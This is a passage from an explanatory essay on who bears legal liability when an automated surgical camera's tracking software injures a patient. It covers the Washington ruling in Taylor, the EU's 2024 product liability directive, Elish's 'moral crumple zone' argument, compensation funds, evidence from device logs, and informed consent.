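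*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that courts in other states are unlikely to follow. Both take the manufacturers' side, but Morrison Foerster's prediction is plausible because Owens relied heavily on the wording of Washington's statute. Elsewhere in the United States, a patient may have to depend on the warnings that reached the surgeon.

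### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

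One wrong target would not be enough to make the tracker defective, because no tracker is perfect. A court would probably look at how often the software confused instruments and whether the camera had a reasonable safeguard against those errors. Under the directive, a product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the comparison with Medtronic's software would help the patient less than it would in a US design claim.

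The pedal also matters less because the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation if a defect and another person's act or omission together cause an injury. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital under national law. The directive's explanatory recitals, in the text from the Council of the European Union, also treat a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable, so a manufacturer cannot assume that surgeons will watch the camera perfectly.

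Patients rarely have the information to prove a defect in a neural network. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused it.
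- **Presumed cause.** If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex cases.** If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity.

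The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the invented case, the rule on complex cases would probably help the patient most. The rule on obvious malfunctions fits poorly because the camera moved smoothly and the picture looked normal.

The directive does not cover carelessness by the surgeon or hospital. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against the surgeon and hospital therefore depend on national law.

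The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and older products generally stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into their own law. Germany published its act only in October 2026, and Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on similar treatment of software, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

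### If the monitor had shown a warning

Suppose a message reading "scissors out of view" had appeared on the monitor two seconds before the cut. In the United States, the message would strengthen the claim against the surgeon, who would have had a specific reason to stop. It would also weaken the claim that the manufacturer failed to warn.

The patient would still have a design claim, though, and could argue that the message came too late for a surgeon to react, that it appeared where the surgeon was not looking, or that surgeons had learned to ignore it after frequent false alarms. In the EU, the recitals state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The message could still help the manufacturer there if it worked well enough to count as part of a safe design.

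Including such an alert with a camera also adds a way for the product to fail. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to do so. If the alert had not gone off, the patient could rely on that failure even if the camera's tracking was otherwise acceptable.

### If the surgeon was untrained

If the surgeon had never practised with automatic following, the hospital would become a more important defendant. Washington law requires hospitals to check that their doctors are competent, and Intuitive's lawyer acknowledged in Taylor that the hospital could not pass this duty to anyone else. The surgeon might also be negligent for using an unfamiliar function on a patient.

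A hospital could easily start using automatic camera following without formally approving it. A surgeon who already has permission to do keyhole surgery may not seem to need new permission when the hospital buys a camera holder, or when a software update adds the function to one it already has. Approving the function separately would be a sensible precaution.

The manufacturer's position depends partly on what it told the hospital about training. Taylor's side argued at trial that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons as well as warn them, but dropped the argument before the supreme court, so Owens did not rule on it. In the EU, the surgeon's lack of training would not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective tracker. But it would affect whether the tracker counted as defective, since courts consider the needs of the intended users, here trained surgeons.

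### If an update had changed the tracker

Suppose the old software could tell crossed instruments apart, but an update installed the previous week had made it worse at doing so. The patient would have a stronger case against the manufacturer, because the earlier version shows that a safer design was possible. If the manufacturer had told the hospital about the change and the hospital had not told its surgeons, the hospital would share the blame.

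An FDA-authorised plan for later changes might have allowed the update without a new submission, but it would not show that the changed software was reasonably safe. The Taylor decision also leaves some doubt about who must receive the warning. Owens based the duty to warn hospitals on a rule about warnings supplied with a product, whereas the statute's rule for warnings after manufacture refers to "product users". A court could decide that an update is a new product or that the hospital is a user, but the Taylor court did not decide either point.

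Under the new EU rules, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, unless the defect came from a software update under its control. But if the robot itself went on sale before 9 December 2026, the patient may have to show that the new rules apply.

Under the directive's wording, an update made after that date brings an older product under the new rules only if the update is itself a substantial modification. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests a broader test, in which any "substantial modification or update" may do so. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a substantial modification must change the product in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or change the hazard. An older robot whose maker had always planned to retrain the tracker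 might therefore stay under the 1985 rules, even if the retraining made the robot more dangerous.

### Does the pedal make the surgeon responsible?

There is a reasonable argument that the surgeon should answer for the harm. The surgeon chose to switch on automatic following, had better information about the anatomy than the software did, and was the only person who could stop both the camera and the scissors in time. A clear rule that the surgeon answers for the operation also discourages inattention and gives the patient one person to hold responsible.

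US aviation has a rule of this kind, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation, even when the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that such rules can misplace blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

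One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and one of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

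Certification made it easier to blame the pilots. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Similarly, if a surgical camera's detector, motors and pedal all met their specifications, an investigation might conclude that only the surgeon had failed, even if the combination of surgeon and camera was unsafe.

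Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician could learn of the fault only when patients reported pain.

The surgeon in the invented case had more information than the Therac-25 technician, because the scissors were visibly missing from the picture, but nothing showed that the software had changed targets. It seems fair to blame the surgeon for moving scissors that were out of sight. It is harder to justify blaming the surgeon for not pressing the pedal, because the pedal is useful only if the surgeon has a reason to press it and enough time.

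Elish's argument applies only partly here because it concerns public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability, and rests on a few well-known accidents. Surgeons also have more freedom than most machine operators, since they can usually decline to use a camera function. Taylor provides a contrast because Bildsten had real control over the most important decision, whether to operate on that patient with the robot.

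### When divided responsibility leaves the patient unpaid

One objection to sharing responsibility more widely is that each defendant can then blame the others. Suppose the patient's losses are $400,000, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the manufacturer, 30% to the surgeon and 20% to the hospital. If each pays only its own share and the manufacturer is bankrupt, the patient receives $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and the defendants have to divide the cost among themselves. US states differ on which rule applies.

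The EU directive makes the companies it covers jointly and severally liable. For example, if a defective tracker from a software supplier caused the injury, the patient could claim the full amount from either the supplier or the robot's manufacturer. This largely answers the objection when the product is defective.

A patient could be seriously injured without anyone being legally at fault. A court might find that the tracker was as safe as people could expect and that the surgeon reacted as well as a competent surgeon would. The patient would then receive nothing. Making surgeons automatically liable would solve this, but they or their insurers would pay for accidents that surgeons could not reasonably have prevented.

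A compensation fund would be fairer. The directive allows member states to set up schemes for patients who cannot obtain compensation from anyone liable under it, preferably without public money. At a hearing in April 2026, Germany's federation of consumer organisations called for an industry-style fund, modelled on the country's travel insolvency fund, if future cases showed a need for one, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). New Zealand goes further and compensates many treatment injuries regardless of fault. Injuries still need to be investigated under a fund, or manufacturers and hospitals will learn little from them.

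### Records that would settle the facts

Most of the disputed facts in the invented case would leave a trace if the system recorded them.

| Record | What it could settle | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Laparoscope video | When the scissors left the picture, and what the surgeon could see | Hospital, and the manufacturer if it receives recordings |
| Mode changes | Whether automatic following was on | Robot's memory or the manufacturer |
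| Commands | Which instrument the surgeon chose, and whether anyone pressed the pedal | Robot's memory or the manufacturer |
| Software's target | When the camera switched to the grasper | Manufacturer, if the system stores it |
| Alerts | Whether a warning appeared, and when | Robot's memory or the manufacturer |
| Software version | Whether an update had changed the tracker | Manufacturer and hospital |
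| Training and service files | Whether the hospital had prepared the surgeon and maintained the robot | Hospital, with some service files at the manufacturer |

The video and the log have to use the same clock. If their clocks differ by two seconds, a warning that appeared two seconds before the cut could seem to have appeared four seconds before it, or at the same moment. This could change a court's view of whether the surgeon had time to react.

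If the tracker does not learn during surgery, experts could also run the saved video through the old and new versions of the software. If only the new version switches to the grasper, that would be strong evidence against the update. The experts would need the original images, since a compressed copy might produce a different result.

Good records can protect surgeons as well as expose their mistakes. If a surgeon pressed the pedal and the camera kept moving, a log of both events would shift attention to the machine. Without the log, the surgeon would have only their memory of a few stressful seconds.

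Raw records need an expert to explain them, as Taylor shows. Taylor's side wanted the jury to see a list of 233 robotic operations at Harrison, with notes on complications. The trial judge excluded it, and Owens agreed. No expert was there to explain the notes, so the jury could not have known which complications were serious or which operations were comparable.

In the United States, each side can normally demand relevant records from the other before trial, though the public may never see them, as in the TruDi lawsuits. German courts have had much narrower powers to order disclosure. Under Germany's new product liability act, they can order it from the defendant and from third parties such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The wording seems broad enough to include a hospital that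 holds the video when the patient has sued only the manufacturer. If a third party refuses, the court does not presume a defect, which is fair to a manufacturer that doesn't control the evidence.

The EU directive also gives manufacturers a reason to build proper logs. According to its recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. But patients injured before the AI Act's postponed logging duties take effect may not be able to rely on them.

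Records also have to be kept long enough to be used in a legal claim. Under the directive, patients have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years from when the product went on sale. Matheson advises manufacturers to review how long they keep safety records. Hospitals should also review how long they keep surgical video, and save it immediately after any serious injury.

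### What patients are told beforehand

Before an operation, the surgeon must explain the main risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's consent. Patients rarely see the manufacturer's warnings. Owens quotes an earlier Washington decision: "The physician decides what facts should be told to the patient."

Owens records that Bildsten obtained Taylor's informed consent, but not whether Taylor knew this would be Bildsten's first unsupervised operation with the robot. Many patients would care more about that than about a description of the machine.

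A patient could reasonably want to know that software will move the camera for part of the operation, how often the surgeon has used it, and whether a person could hold the camera instead. The surgeon should also tell the patient that studies have been too small to measure rare injuries, and whether the manufacturer will receive the video. Surgeons don't normally describe every instrument they use, though, and few patients would benefit from an explanation of how a tracker works.

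A signed consent form does not excuse negligence, because a patient who accepts a risk of bleeding has not agreed to careless surgery. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. In the United States, a patient who sues over poor consent usually has to show that better information would have led to a different decision. That would be hard to show in the invented case if the patient needed the operation and would have accepted the automated camera anyway.
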